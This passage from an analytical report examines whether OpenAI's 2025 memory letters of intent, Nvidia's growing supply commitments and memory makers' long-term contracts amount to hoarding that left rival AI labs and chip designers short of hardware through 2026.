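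Burch's choice of 12 months is much more questionable. The letters set no duration, and Burch acknowledges that OpenAI could buy for a longer or shorter time. A full year of purchases at the 2029 rate may be reasonable for 2029, but Burch compares that total with a data center plan from 2025 and with chips that will be several generations old by then. A fairer test would compare 900,000 wafers a month with what OpenAI could use at the pace it will be building in 2029.

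### Newer chips and larger plans

Both the chips and the plans have grown since Burch's estimate. Nvidia announced that its newer Vera Rubin boards would have up to 288 gigabytes of HBM on each of the two GPUs and up to 1.5 terabytes of low-power memory for the processor. If this memory needs as much wafer area per gigabyte as in Burch's estimate, each board would need about 1.1 wafers, more than twice as many as a GB200 board.

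But a Vera Rubin board also draws more power, so a gigawatt can power fewer of them. The table assumes that a rack of 36 boards draws 200 kilowatts.

| | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per board | 384 GB | 576 GB |
| Other memory per board | 480 GB | 1,536 GB |
| Wafers per board | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Boards per gigawatt | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Wafers for 10 gigawatts | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
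| The same, if HBM takes three times the area of other memory | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |

Newer chips therefore raise the need by only about a fifth to a third. OpenAI's larger plans raise it more. In its memo to investors, OpenAI planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030, about 28 more than it had in 2025. Filling those 28 gigawatts with Vera Rubin boards would take roughly 5.5 to 7 million wafers, or about 100,000 a month over five years. That is a ninth of the target in the letters. OpenAI may build faster toward the end, but even if it added half of the 28 gigawatts in a single year, it would need fewer than 300,000 wafers a month.

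If the 900,000 wafers had been a firm monthly order, OpenAI would have ordered far more than its current plan requires. But if Kim meant 900,000 wafers in all of 2029, that would be slightly less than OpenAI needs in an average year. The companies' statements make an annual figure unlikely, but the accusation of hoarding depends on the figure being monthly.

OpenAI had a much bigger ambition in 2025 that would explain the monthly figure. A week before the letters, Altman wrote on his blog that he wanted OpenAI to be able to add a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, which he said would take years. With Vera Rubin boards, adding 52 gigawatts a year would require about 10 to 13 million wafers a year, and the letters' target comes to 10.8 million. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody could have known in 2025 exactly how much memory a gigawatt would need in 2029, but it suggests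 that the companies calculated their target from Altman's ambition.

Whether that counts as excess depends on what OpenAI expected to build. If it sincerely expected to add a gigawatt a week, it would have expected to use all this memory. A plan on that scale was probably unrealistic, but ordering memory for it would be different from secretly stockpiling.

People in the Korean chip industry seem to have expected purchases far below the target of 900,000 wafers a month. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Secure a Solid "Cash Cow" Despite Economic Slowdown* put the new demand at up to 100 trillion won over four years, or about $71 billion. Burch's figures imply about 1,200 usable 2-gigabyte dies per wafer. At $5 a die, roughly a fifth of the price of a chip that size at the end of 2025, $71 billion would buy about 12 million wafers. They would last just over a year at the target rate, so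 the estimate makes sense only if purchases stayed well below that rate for most of the four years.

The calculations above also assume that OpenAI would supply the memory for all its hardware. But Nvidia buys the memory for the boards it sells, so OpenAI needs its own supply only for accelerators it designs itself. DIGITIMES reported speculation that OpenAI wanted the Korean memory for these chips, which it was developing with Broadcom. If the 900,000 wafers were only for those chips, the target was even more excessive. However, Samsung called the number OpenAI's "memory demand", which could also include memory that reaches OpenAI inside Nvidia's servers.

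### What came of the letters

In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their data center campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 gigawatts to 2, according to The Deep Dive, a small financial news site. The companies could not agree on financing, and OpenAI had changed its capacity requirements several times. The site presented this as a sign that the demand behind the letters was "unraveling".

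The cancellation shows that OpenAI's plans were less certain than its announcements suggested. But the missing 0.8 gigawatts would have needed at most about 200,000 wafers, less than a week's production at the rate in the letters. And OpenAI told investors about its 30-gigawatt plan the month after the cancellation.

Neither OpenAI nor the Korean makers have announced a firm purchase contract to follow the letters. Altman attended a summit in San Francisco in July 2026 where the South Korean government announced memory agreements worth $950 billion, but AFP's *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* names only Nvidia and Broadcom as customers. Some of Broadcom's memory may go into the accelerators it is developing with OpenAI. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Samsung to produce next-generation chips, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation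 chips*. *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026) adds that the partnership covers next-generation memory. OpenAI could also have signed a contract privately, since it doesn't have to disclose its purchases.

Altman returned to Seoul at the end of October 2026, a year after signing the letters. He met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of its chip business, and had lunch with Chey and executives from SK hynix. Samsung described its meeting as a seminar on using AI in management, but 박 (2026) reported in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* that Altman had brought Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware. The contents of the SK talks remained private, but 박 thought they had probably covered HBM supply.

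TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* said it was reasonable, but not certain, to read the visit as a push for more memory, and noted that neither company announced a supply deal. OpenAI had reason to want more. In September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it lacked capacity to serve them. By the time of Altman's visit, Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and SK hynix had promised or was negotiating to sell its output through 2029.

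This is good evidence that the letters had not secured all the memory OpenAI wanted, and it is hard to reconcile with a large stockpile in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the original motive, because a company might have tried to corner the market and failed, and a reservation for 2029 would not relieve a shortage of computing power in 2026.

Two days before the trip, the podcast Cheeky Pint released an interview in which Altman said it was "quite terrible" that personal computers held so much of the world's DRAM. The remark fits the theory that OpenAI wants to keep AI off personal devices, but Altman may simply have been complaining that he was short of memory while other people's computers left it unused.

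### Can a letter that binds nobody raise prices?

The letters could have tightened the market even if OpenAI received no chips under them. Memory makers might have prepared their factories for OpenAI and offered less to everyone else. Other customers might have ordered early to get ahead of OpenAI, and traders might have held back stock, hoping to sell it for more.

SK hynix's shares rose 12% the day after the announcement, to their highest level in more than two decades, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025). TrendForce relayed a warning from industry sources that the makers might have to shift production toward HBM to meet demand on this scale, which would make ordinary DRAM scarcer and more expensive. Burch wrote that Samsung stopped quoting DDR5 prices in November because it could not promise supply beyond its existing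 contracts. That same month, Tom saw the price of a 32-gigabyte memory kit rise by 156% in about three weeks.

But prices had started to rise before the letters. According to Burch, the flash memory maker Sandisk raised its prices by 10% in early September 2025, and Micron raised its own by 30% within two weeks. Inventories had also been shrinking for months, and the cloud companies' open-ended orders to Micron that October would have frightened other buyers even without the letters.

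The target was years away, which should also have limited its effect. Suppose other buyers thought there was a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would take all 900,000 wafers a month in 2029. On TechInsights' figures, they would expect to lose 4% of the world's output, and less if the makers built new factories. Few companies would respond by stockpiling memory in 2025, since it would be outdated by 2029. Buyers had much more reason to worry about 2026, for which the letters specified no quantity.

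Buyers may have reacted to headlines about 40% of the world's memory without noticing the date or the lack of a commitment. They may also have counted some demand twice. If OpenAI's 900,000 wafers included the memory in Nvidia's servers, anyone who added that figure to Nvidia's orders would have overestimated the coming shortage.

The Deep Dive also attributes Micron's decision to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to the signal OpenAI sent with the letters. When Micron announced the closure in December 2025, it said that data center demand had grown and that it wanted to serve its "larger, strategic customers" better. The timing fits The Deep Dive's explanation, but Micron was not a party to the letters, and many other data center customers wanted more memory than it could make.

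The letters most likely made the panic of late 2025 somewhat worse, but had much less to do with the high prices that followed. Contract prices rose by about another 60% in the second quarter of 2026, just after the Abilene expansion fell through, even though it was clear by then that OpenAI was not placing orders on the scale of the letters. In late October SK hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. Some of those requests were probably inflated too, but they came a year after the letters, from customers who were by then signing contracts of their own.

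## How much future supply is already under contract

OpenAI could abandon its letters at little cost, but other buyers signed agreements in 2026 that would be much more expensive to break. Nvidia's are the best documented because it reports the total to investors.

### Nvidia's commitments since 2025

Nvidia's "supply and capacity" commitments are parts it has agreed to buy and factory capacity it has agreed to pay for. They totaled $50.3 billion at the end of October 2025, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, an anonymous summary of the company's quarterly filing. Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp* reports that this was 63% more than three months earlier, which puts the July 2025 figure at about $31 billion.

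Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives $119 billion for April 2026 and $279 billion for July. Shilov reported $390 billion for October 2026. Schilling gives the same number in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* and identifies it as supply commitments.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue in that quarter | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
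| July 2025 | About $31 billion | $46.7 billion | 0.7 |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

In the year to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue doubled and its commitments grew almost eightfold. The increase in commitments may not reflect hoarding, because the total can grow without Nvidia reserving more chips per year, for example when prices rise. Nvidia attributed the jump to $279 billion mainly to memory. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*, a report from the Korean news agency Yonhap, linked it to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Conventional DRAM cost at least three times as much by then as in late 2025. HBM prices rose less, so higher prices probably explain a large part of the increase but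 not all of it.

Longer contracts also increase the total. A company that buys $30 billion of memory a year has commitments of $30 billion if it signs for one year and $90 billion if it signs for three. Nvidia's July commitments include $87 billion for fiscal 2028, which ends in late January 2028, and $88 billion for fiscal 2029, but only $12 billion for all later years. In November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala.

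### Commitments and guarantees

Some headline totals are much larger because they combine different kinds of promises. Tom's Hardware published *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* the day before Nvidia released its October results. The figure matches the sum of all the promises in Nvidia's July commentary, and only a fifth of that sum is guarantees.

| Promise, July 2026 | Amount |
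|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion |
| Cloud services, data center leases, investments and equipment | $87 billion |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies, and leases meant for others | $56 billion |
| Guarantees, including those signed in August | $108.5 billion |
| Total | $530.5 billion |

Nvidia pays on a guarantee only if the party it backs fails to pay. Nearly all of the $108.5 billion in guarantees would cover OpenAI's leases at SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus in Ohio, and none of it reserves memory or packaging. The first part takes effect in fiscal 2029 at the earliest, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

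Tom's Hardware also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia's supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in a single quarter. The largest quarterly rise in Nvidia's own figures was $160 billion. The claimed amount would be roughly right for the nine months from October 2025 to July 2026, when commitments rose by $229 billion.

In November Shilov put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the $390 billion for supply leaves $150 billion, close to the $143 billion of other commitments Nvidia had in July, excluding guarantees. The new total therefore probably excludes guarantees too, so comparing it with the earlier $530 billion, which includes them, would hide most of the growth.

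### Has Nvidia reserved more than it can sell?

Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028. If revenue in the quarter ending in January 2027 only matches the previous quarter's, the company will take in about $409 billion in fiscal 2027 and $717 billion in fiscal 2028.

Supply commitments are better compared with what Nvidia's products cost to make, since it sells them for about four times as much. On Nvidia's August call, Kress forecast a gross margin of 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, so products that sell for $717 billion would cost about $197 billion to make.

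| Period | Supply commitments, July 2026 | Estimated cost of products sold |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion | $62 billion |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | $87 billion | $197 billion |
| Both periods | $179 billion | $259 billion |

In the first period, Nvidia had agreed to buy more than it would use, which makes sense for a company preparing for much higher sales the next year. Over the full 18 months, its commitments and the $32 billion of inventory it already held would cover only about four-fifths of its costs, so in July it had not reserved more than its own forecast required.

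A rough count of the hardware gives a similar answer. Nvidia says 1.5 million of its GPUs could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, so $717 billion of revenue would mean about 6 million GPUs. If each has 288 gigabytes of HBM, the HBM would cost $42 billion to $78 billion at TrendForce's 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. That would use up much of the $87 billion Nvidia had committed for the year, before Nvidia paid for any other memory, processors or packaging.

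Nvidia has less room for error with the $390 billion total. Suppose it has to pay all of that by January 2029 and its sales stop growing after fiscal 2028. Its products would cost about $427 billion to make over that period, so it could still use everything it had reserved. But if sales stay at their fiscal 2027 level, the cost would be about $258 billion, and Nvidia would have committed to over $130 billion more than it needed. The real excess would probably be smaller, because some agreements run past January 2029.

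Whether Nvidia has overbought therefore depends mostly on whether its growth forecast is right. Some large promises from customers support that forecast. 卜 reports in *AI需求仍在狂飙！英伟达最新披露* that Anthropic has signed contracts worth more than $180 billion with several cloud companies for 2.6 gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity, with deliveries through 2028. Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028.

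But some of the demand depends on Nvidia's own financial backing. Kress expects about a quarter of the next year's business to come from AI labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet. If investors lost confidence in those labs, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay on its guarantees while it still owed its suppliers for memory. 卜 notes that large memory commitments may reflect confidence in future orders or serve as a hedge against shortage, and advises investors to watch the prepayment and cancellation terms.

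Nvidia has already had to pay for orders it could not use. In 2025 the American government began requiring a license to export the H20, an accelerator Nvidia made for China, and demand for it collapsed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. That October it still had $2.77 billion of liabilities for purchases it did not expect to need, equal to about 5.5% of its supply commitments. This is direct evidence of excess orders, but the amount is small and probably includes some of the H20 orders.

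### What the memory makers have signed

The three big memory makers used to negotiate prices every quarter or year, and customers could change their quantities fairly easily. *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales*, a Korea Herald article carried by The Star, reports that by mid-2026 new agreements often ran for three to five years, with fixed volumes and a price floor or formula. Many also required prepayments, collateral or financial guarantees, according to JPMorgan.

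Samsung had completed agreements with five large data center customers and was close to signing with five other large AI customers. It expected long-term agreements to cover 60% to 70% of its medium- to long-term memory capacity once all ten had signed. SK hynix had finished negotiating with about ten customers and was talking to more. Micron disclosed 16 agreements in June, backed by $22 billion in prepayments and other commitments, including $18 billion in cash.

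The practice has spread to smaller makers. Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM company, said long-term agreements covered about half of its capacity, and the flash maker Sandisk had signed eight customers.

These contracts leave some memory for buyers without them, but they concentrate the shortage on those buyers. Suppose a maker can produce 100 units and customers want 130. If it fills the same share of every order, each customer gets 77% of what it wants. But if customers who want 65 units have contracts for the full amount, the others, who also want 65, have to share the remaining 35. They get only 54% of what they want, even though nobody has ordered more.

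Long contracts also carry risks for the makers. An analyst at SK Securities called them "mutual hostage-taking". SK hynix had agreed to HBM prices before the big increases of 2026. Its share of DRAM revenue fell to 26% in the second quarter, barely ahead of Micron's 25%, and the research firm Counterpoint gave those contracts as one reason. A maker that has promised to keep producing an older kind of memory may also be slow to switch to a more profitable product.

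### The $950 billion announced in San Francisco

In July 2026, the South Korean government announced that Samsung and SK hynix would supply American companies under agreements worth $950 billion. That is the biggest figure of 2026, but also one of the least firm. According to AFP, SK hynix had a planned cooperation agreement to supply $750 billion of memory to Nvidia and other companies over five years, and Samsung had a five-year, $200 billion memorandum of understanding with Broadcom, which included manufacturing processors as well as memory.

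The presidential adviser who announced the total said the companies had agreed to "pursue cooperation", and Samsung used similar words about Broadcom. Nvidia (2026) listed a "multiyear technology partnership" with SK hynix among its highlights for the quarter but gave no amount.

Nvidia's accounts also suggest that much of the $750 billion was not yet binding. On July 26, a day after the announcement, Nvidia had $279 billion committed to all its suppliers combined. Even if all of that had been committed to SK hynix, the other $471 billion would have had to come from other customers or from contracts Nvidia had not yet signed. Some of the $111 billion increase by October may have come from turning the July plan into contracts. For the same reason, adding the Korean total to Nvidia's commitments would count some memory twice.

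| Deal | Announced size | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and all its suppliers | $390 billion | Supply commitments in its accounts |
| Micron and 16 customers | $22 billion in prepayments and other commitments | Signed, with $18 billion in cash |
| Samsung and ten customers | 60% to 70% of future memory capacity | Five had signed, five were close |
| SK hynix and about ten customers | No total given | Negotiations finished |
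| SK hynix with Nvidia and others | $750 billion over five years | Planned |
| Samsung and Broadcom | $200 billion over five years | Memorandum |
| OpenAI with Samsung and SK hynix | Up to 900,000 wafers a month | Letters of intent |

### Who holds the HBM and the packaging

HBM is the most heavily reserved kind of memory, and Samsung has none left to sell for 2027. SK hynix says it has promised its output through 2029 or is negotiating to sell it, but customers who are still negotiating can leave.

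Neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish how much each customer has reserved. Nvidia is almost certainly the largest buyer of HBM, since it sells about 86% of accelerators, but it reports its commitments in dollars and combines HBM with ordinary memory, processors and packaging. Converting those figures into a share of the world's HBM or of TSMC's packaging lines would require guessing at confidential prices.

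Tom's Hardware asserts that Nvidia's purchasing "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and other manufacturers. The claim is plausible for packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market and competitors have few alternatives. But a large reservation by Nvidia would not prove it without evidence of how much capacity was left and how much the rivals had asked for.

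Nvidia has also been paying to expand packaging outside TSMC. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six major suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, with the new capacity arriving in 2027 and 2028. When Nvidia announced more work with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL in November, its head of operations, Debora Shoquist, called its supply chain "a strategic advantage".

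### Old factories and new ones

Contracts that pay for new capacity, like Nvidia's substrate deal with Kinsus, harm other buyers less than contracts for existing output. Companies tend to describe both as expansion in press releases, so delivery dates are often the best way to tell them apart.

By that test, most of Nvidia's July commitments draw on factories that already exist or are under construction. Adding memory capacity takes at least two years, and $179 billion of the $279 billion falls due by January 2028. New plants could supply some of the remaining $100 billion. The dates are only a rough guide, since Nvidia may pay for some parts before it receives them, but they suggest that most of the memory it has contracted for will come from factories that would exist without those contracts.

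By contrast, Nvidia's deals for substrates, packaging and testing pay for specific expansions. These deals are probably much smaller than its memory contracts, since Nvidia attributed the big rise in its commitments primarily to memory, but they could still matter a great deal to competitors. A chip designer with plenty of memory can't ship an accelerator without a substrate, so new substrate capacity could relieve a bottleneck for everyone if Nvidia's older orders move to the new lines.

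Micron's $18 billion in cash falls between the two. Prepayments can help a maker finance a factory, but Micron was already building in Idaho before it disclosed the agreements, and customers want memory before those plants reach full production. Some of the money therefore probably buys priority at existing plants.

### What take-or-pay and prepayment change

Take-or-pay makes it more expensive to order too much. The newsvendor example shows how much this could matter. The cloud company in that example expects to need 100 units, give or take 30, and loses 40 for each unit it lacks.

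| Terms of the order | Cost of a surplus unit | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer can cancel for a small fee | 1 | 159 |
| Take-or-pay, and surplus units resell at a small loss | 10 | 125 |
| Take-or-pay, and surplus units resell at a large loss | 40 | 100 |

A buyer that signs a take-or-pay contract is therefore more likely to need what it ordered than one that signs a letter of intent, so the 2026 agreements are better evidence of real demand than OpenAI's letters were. But a take-or-pay clause has little effect while buyers can resell a surplus at a profit. It will restrain them more once prices stop rising.

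The clause also makes it less likely that reserved hardware will sit in a warehouse. A company that owes the money either way saves nothing by leaving a chip unused, so it will run even fairly unimportant work on it unless someone offers a good price for it. This weakens any theory of hoarding that depends on secret stockpiles. But a competitor that needed those chips is no better off if they are busy with someone else's unimportant work.

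Prepayment favors companies that can borrow cheaply. Suppose a memory maker wants $100 in cash two years before delivery. A company that borrows at 5% pays about $10 in interest, while a startup that borrows at 15% pays about $32. The startup pays a fifth more in total for its memory under the same contract, and a startup that can't borrow at all can't sign it.

Nvidia has little difficulty financing its supply commitments. In the quarter to July 2026 it borrowed $25 billion and still returned $26 billion to its shareholders. Its cash flow statement shows a net outflow of only $5.5 billion for prepaid expenses and other assets. Even if all of that went to suppliers, it would equal about 3% of the $160 billion by which Nvidia's supply commitments grew. Suppliers apparently accepted promises of later payment for most of the rest.

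Binding contracts therefore make it less likely that buyers are placing large orders they don't intend to complete. They also add to the concern that rich companies can reserve hardware that poorer ones need just as much.

### Exclusivity, resale and refusals to supply

A contract could do more direct harm if it barred a supplier from selling to the buyer's competitors or let the buyer stop others from reselling their chips. No public document shows such a clause in any memory or packaging contract for AI hardware. This is only moderately reassuring, because the contracts are confidential and companies would have little reason to publicize a clause that might draw the attention of competition authorities.

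The best-documented exclusivity clause reserves the Portsmouth campus for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia says OpenAI's leases there run for 20 years and that the clause is "subject to limited exceptions". The clause limits what OpenAI can install at the site, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from using other accelerators elsewhere or Samsung from selling HBM to AMD.

Still, 4.25 gigawatts is more than twice OpenAI's total capacity in 2025, and Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site. Nvidia's credit can therefore keep rival accelerators out of a large part of a customer's future capacity.

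Among the suppliers, Kinsus comes closest to exclusivity because it has dedicated substrate capacity to Nvidia. The Nvidia announcement mentions no limit on what Kinsus may sell to others from the rest of its factories.

Some evidence points against an effort to block resale. Nvidia has told investors that it could move hardware to other customers, and it expects to transfer $20 billion of its signed data center leases to other companies. The memory makers' questions about final customers could discourage resale, but those checks come from sellers, not competing buyers.

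Competitors can run short of memory even if no supplier refuses to sell to them. If Samsung completes all ten of its agreements, only 30% to 40% of its future capacity will be available to everyone else. A company that arrives late may find that Samsung is free to sell to it but has already promised other customers the memory it needs.

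## Have competitors gone without?

Long contracts leave less memory for latecomers, though they may still find enough hardware elsewhere. The best test of whether competitors have been shut out is what hardware each group of them ended up with. Frontier labs have the most to gain from each other's shortages, and they are the best documented group.

### Computing power at the five largest labs

Labs use different accelerators, so Epoch AI converts them into Nvidia H100-equivalents. A Google TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

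The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
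| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI probably had the most computing power, but Anthropic was catching up. On the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic went from 54% of OpenAI's computing power to 68% in a year. It had an estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that year.

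The estimate for Anthropic is uncertain because it relies mainly on OpenAI's memo to investors. Anthropic's spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2025 compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion, suggests a smaller fleet. But Anthropic gained on this measure too, as its spending rose from 37% of OpenAI's in 2024 to 42% in 2025.

OpenAI also used too little of the world's AI computing power to leave competitors short by itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% and concludes that the five labs together probably used less than half.

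Google had a better opportunity to keep hardware from competing labs. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and DeepMind used only about a third of that. About half of Google's capacity went to its cloud business, which runs Google's own models for business customers but also rents hardware to Anthropic, a competitor it could have refused.

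These figures all predate the worst of the memory shortage. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, which would mean Anthropic had caught up during the shortage. 22V Research (2026) added up Anthropic's deals and expects it to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade, about what OpenAI plans for 2030. The firm concedes that its timing could be imprecise.

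Epoch AI's data covers only the five largest American developers, so the comparison would miss a lab that stayed small because it couldn't get chips.

### How Anthropic dealt with its shortage

Anthropic has run short of compute. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The company later described a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" in the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

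Anthropic ran short because it underestimated how much computing power it would need. It arranges computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered most of its April 2026 capacity by the spring of 2025. But its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had underestimated its needs in the past. This mistake would have left it short even if no competitor had bought extra hardware.

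Anthropic soon found more hardware through a competitor. By May it had agreed to rent part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 alone equaled a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic had been using in December.

Anthropic probably paid a high price. Epoch AI put the rent at up to $15 billion a year. If that covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.71 an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with about $1.95 in 2024. If the rent also covered an equal amount of hardware in Colossus 2, the price would be about $2.85, still almost 50% more than in 2024.

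SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, is strong evidence against a general effort to keep hardware from rivals. SpaceX could have left Colossus 1 idle or kept it for its own models, but it accepted a good offer, as a company holding hardware only for its own use would do. It has also rented capacity to Google.

Anthropic also found other suppliers. In April it committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs, expects 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reported that AMD agreed to sell Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts of accelerators.

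Anthropic can switch between suppliers more easily than a new lab could. Its models run on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and accelerators from Nvidia and AMD. According to the prospectus, quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the software that divides the work between them took "years of significant investment to build".

By November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion was due in the year beginning in October 2026. For comparison, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

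A signed contract does not guarantee a working data center. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction and when it would have power. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's commitments include $213.8 billion that either side may be able to terminate or that depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. But Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, so the conditions matter mostly for later years.

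The more immediate danger is that SpaceX can cancel its two agreements with Anthropic, which are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice. SpaceX can give notice on the first in January 2027 and on the second in March, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, based on the smaller amount of capacity it was renting at the time.

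Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". Any of the three could shut Anthropic out more effectively than OpenAI could by ordering extra memory, because they control data centers that Anthropic already uses. But they would lose a lot of rent, and all three own shares in Anthropic.

### What the labs gave up

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora used a lot of computing power when every frontier lab was short of it. In late 2025, OpenAI had limited free users to six videos a day, and the head of Sora wrote that "our GPUs are melting". TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* notes that Google restricted its image generator around the same time.

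OpenAI may also have given up a new model. Longport's *From Limelight to Abrupt Exit* says the company cancelled plans to train a video model for ChatGPT, partly because another model, codenamed Spud, urgently needed more computing power. This is the clearest claim that a lab dropped a training run for lack of hardware, but Longport is an investor site and gives little evidence for it.

Sora was also failing as a product. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that it was losing about $1 million a day and that its daily users had fallen from a peak of around a million to less than half that. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, had just told employees to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. The shortage forced OpenAI to choose between products, and Sora was an easy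 one to drop.

OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other lab when it made these cuts. A lab can therefore run short even if nobody has taken its share, because it can almost always put more hardware to good use.

Labs also decide whether a shortage falls on their research or their customers. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between the two. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. A lab in that position could lift its usage limits by doing less research, so keeping the limits puts its next model ahead of its current customers.

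### Have chip designers lost sales?

AMD has not been shut out of the market, as it might have been if Nvidia had locked up the supply of memory and packaging. Both leading labs plan to use its accelerators on a large scale. Anthropic has a deal with AMD, and *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to rent OpenAI 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X accelerators over six years.

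These deals don't show that AMD can build everything it could sell. Anthropic's purchase is for "up to" 2 gigawatts, and AMD still has to obtain the HBM and packaging. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence that AMD is short of customers rather than parts. A company that can sell everything it makes has less need to finance buyers, yet Nvidia finances its customers too, even though it says it can't meet demand.

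Broadcom's biggest customers seem well supplied. Anthropic wants 5 gigawatts through Broadcom in 2027, more than two and a half times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Broadcom would be taking a big risk by telling investors about demand on that scale if it doubted it could get the memory.

The best-documented lost sales are Nvidia's own. Its customers' forecasts for fiscal 2028 exceed the growth it expects to deliver by around $100 billion in revenue, though some of that demand may be exaggerated.

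Smaller designers are in a much weaker position. Suppose a start-up wants to build 10,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes of HBM each. At TrendForce's 2027 prices, the HBM alone would cost $69 million to $127 million, and the memory maker may want part of that before the start-up has sold anything. A few designers, such as Cerebras, avoid HBM by putting the memory on the processor, but they still depend on TSMC to make the processors.

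A small designer that can't get HBM may never announce a product, so its lost sales won't show up in anyone's accounts. Lock-out is therefore more plausible for small designers than for AMD, but also much harder to prove.

### Chips that cannot be plugged in

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had AI chips in stock that it could not plug in because it did not have enough finished data centers with power. Large numbers of idle chips are normal in an industry growing this fast, so they don't necessarily indicate hoarding, even though other companies could have used them.

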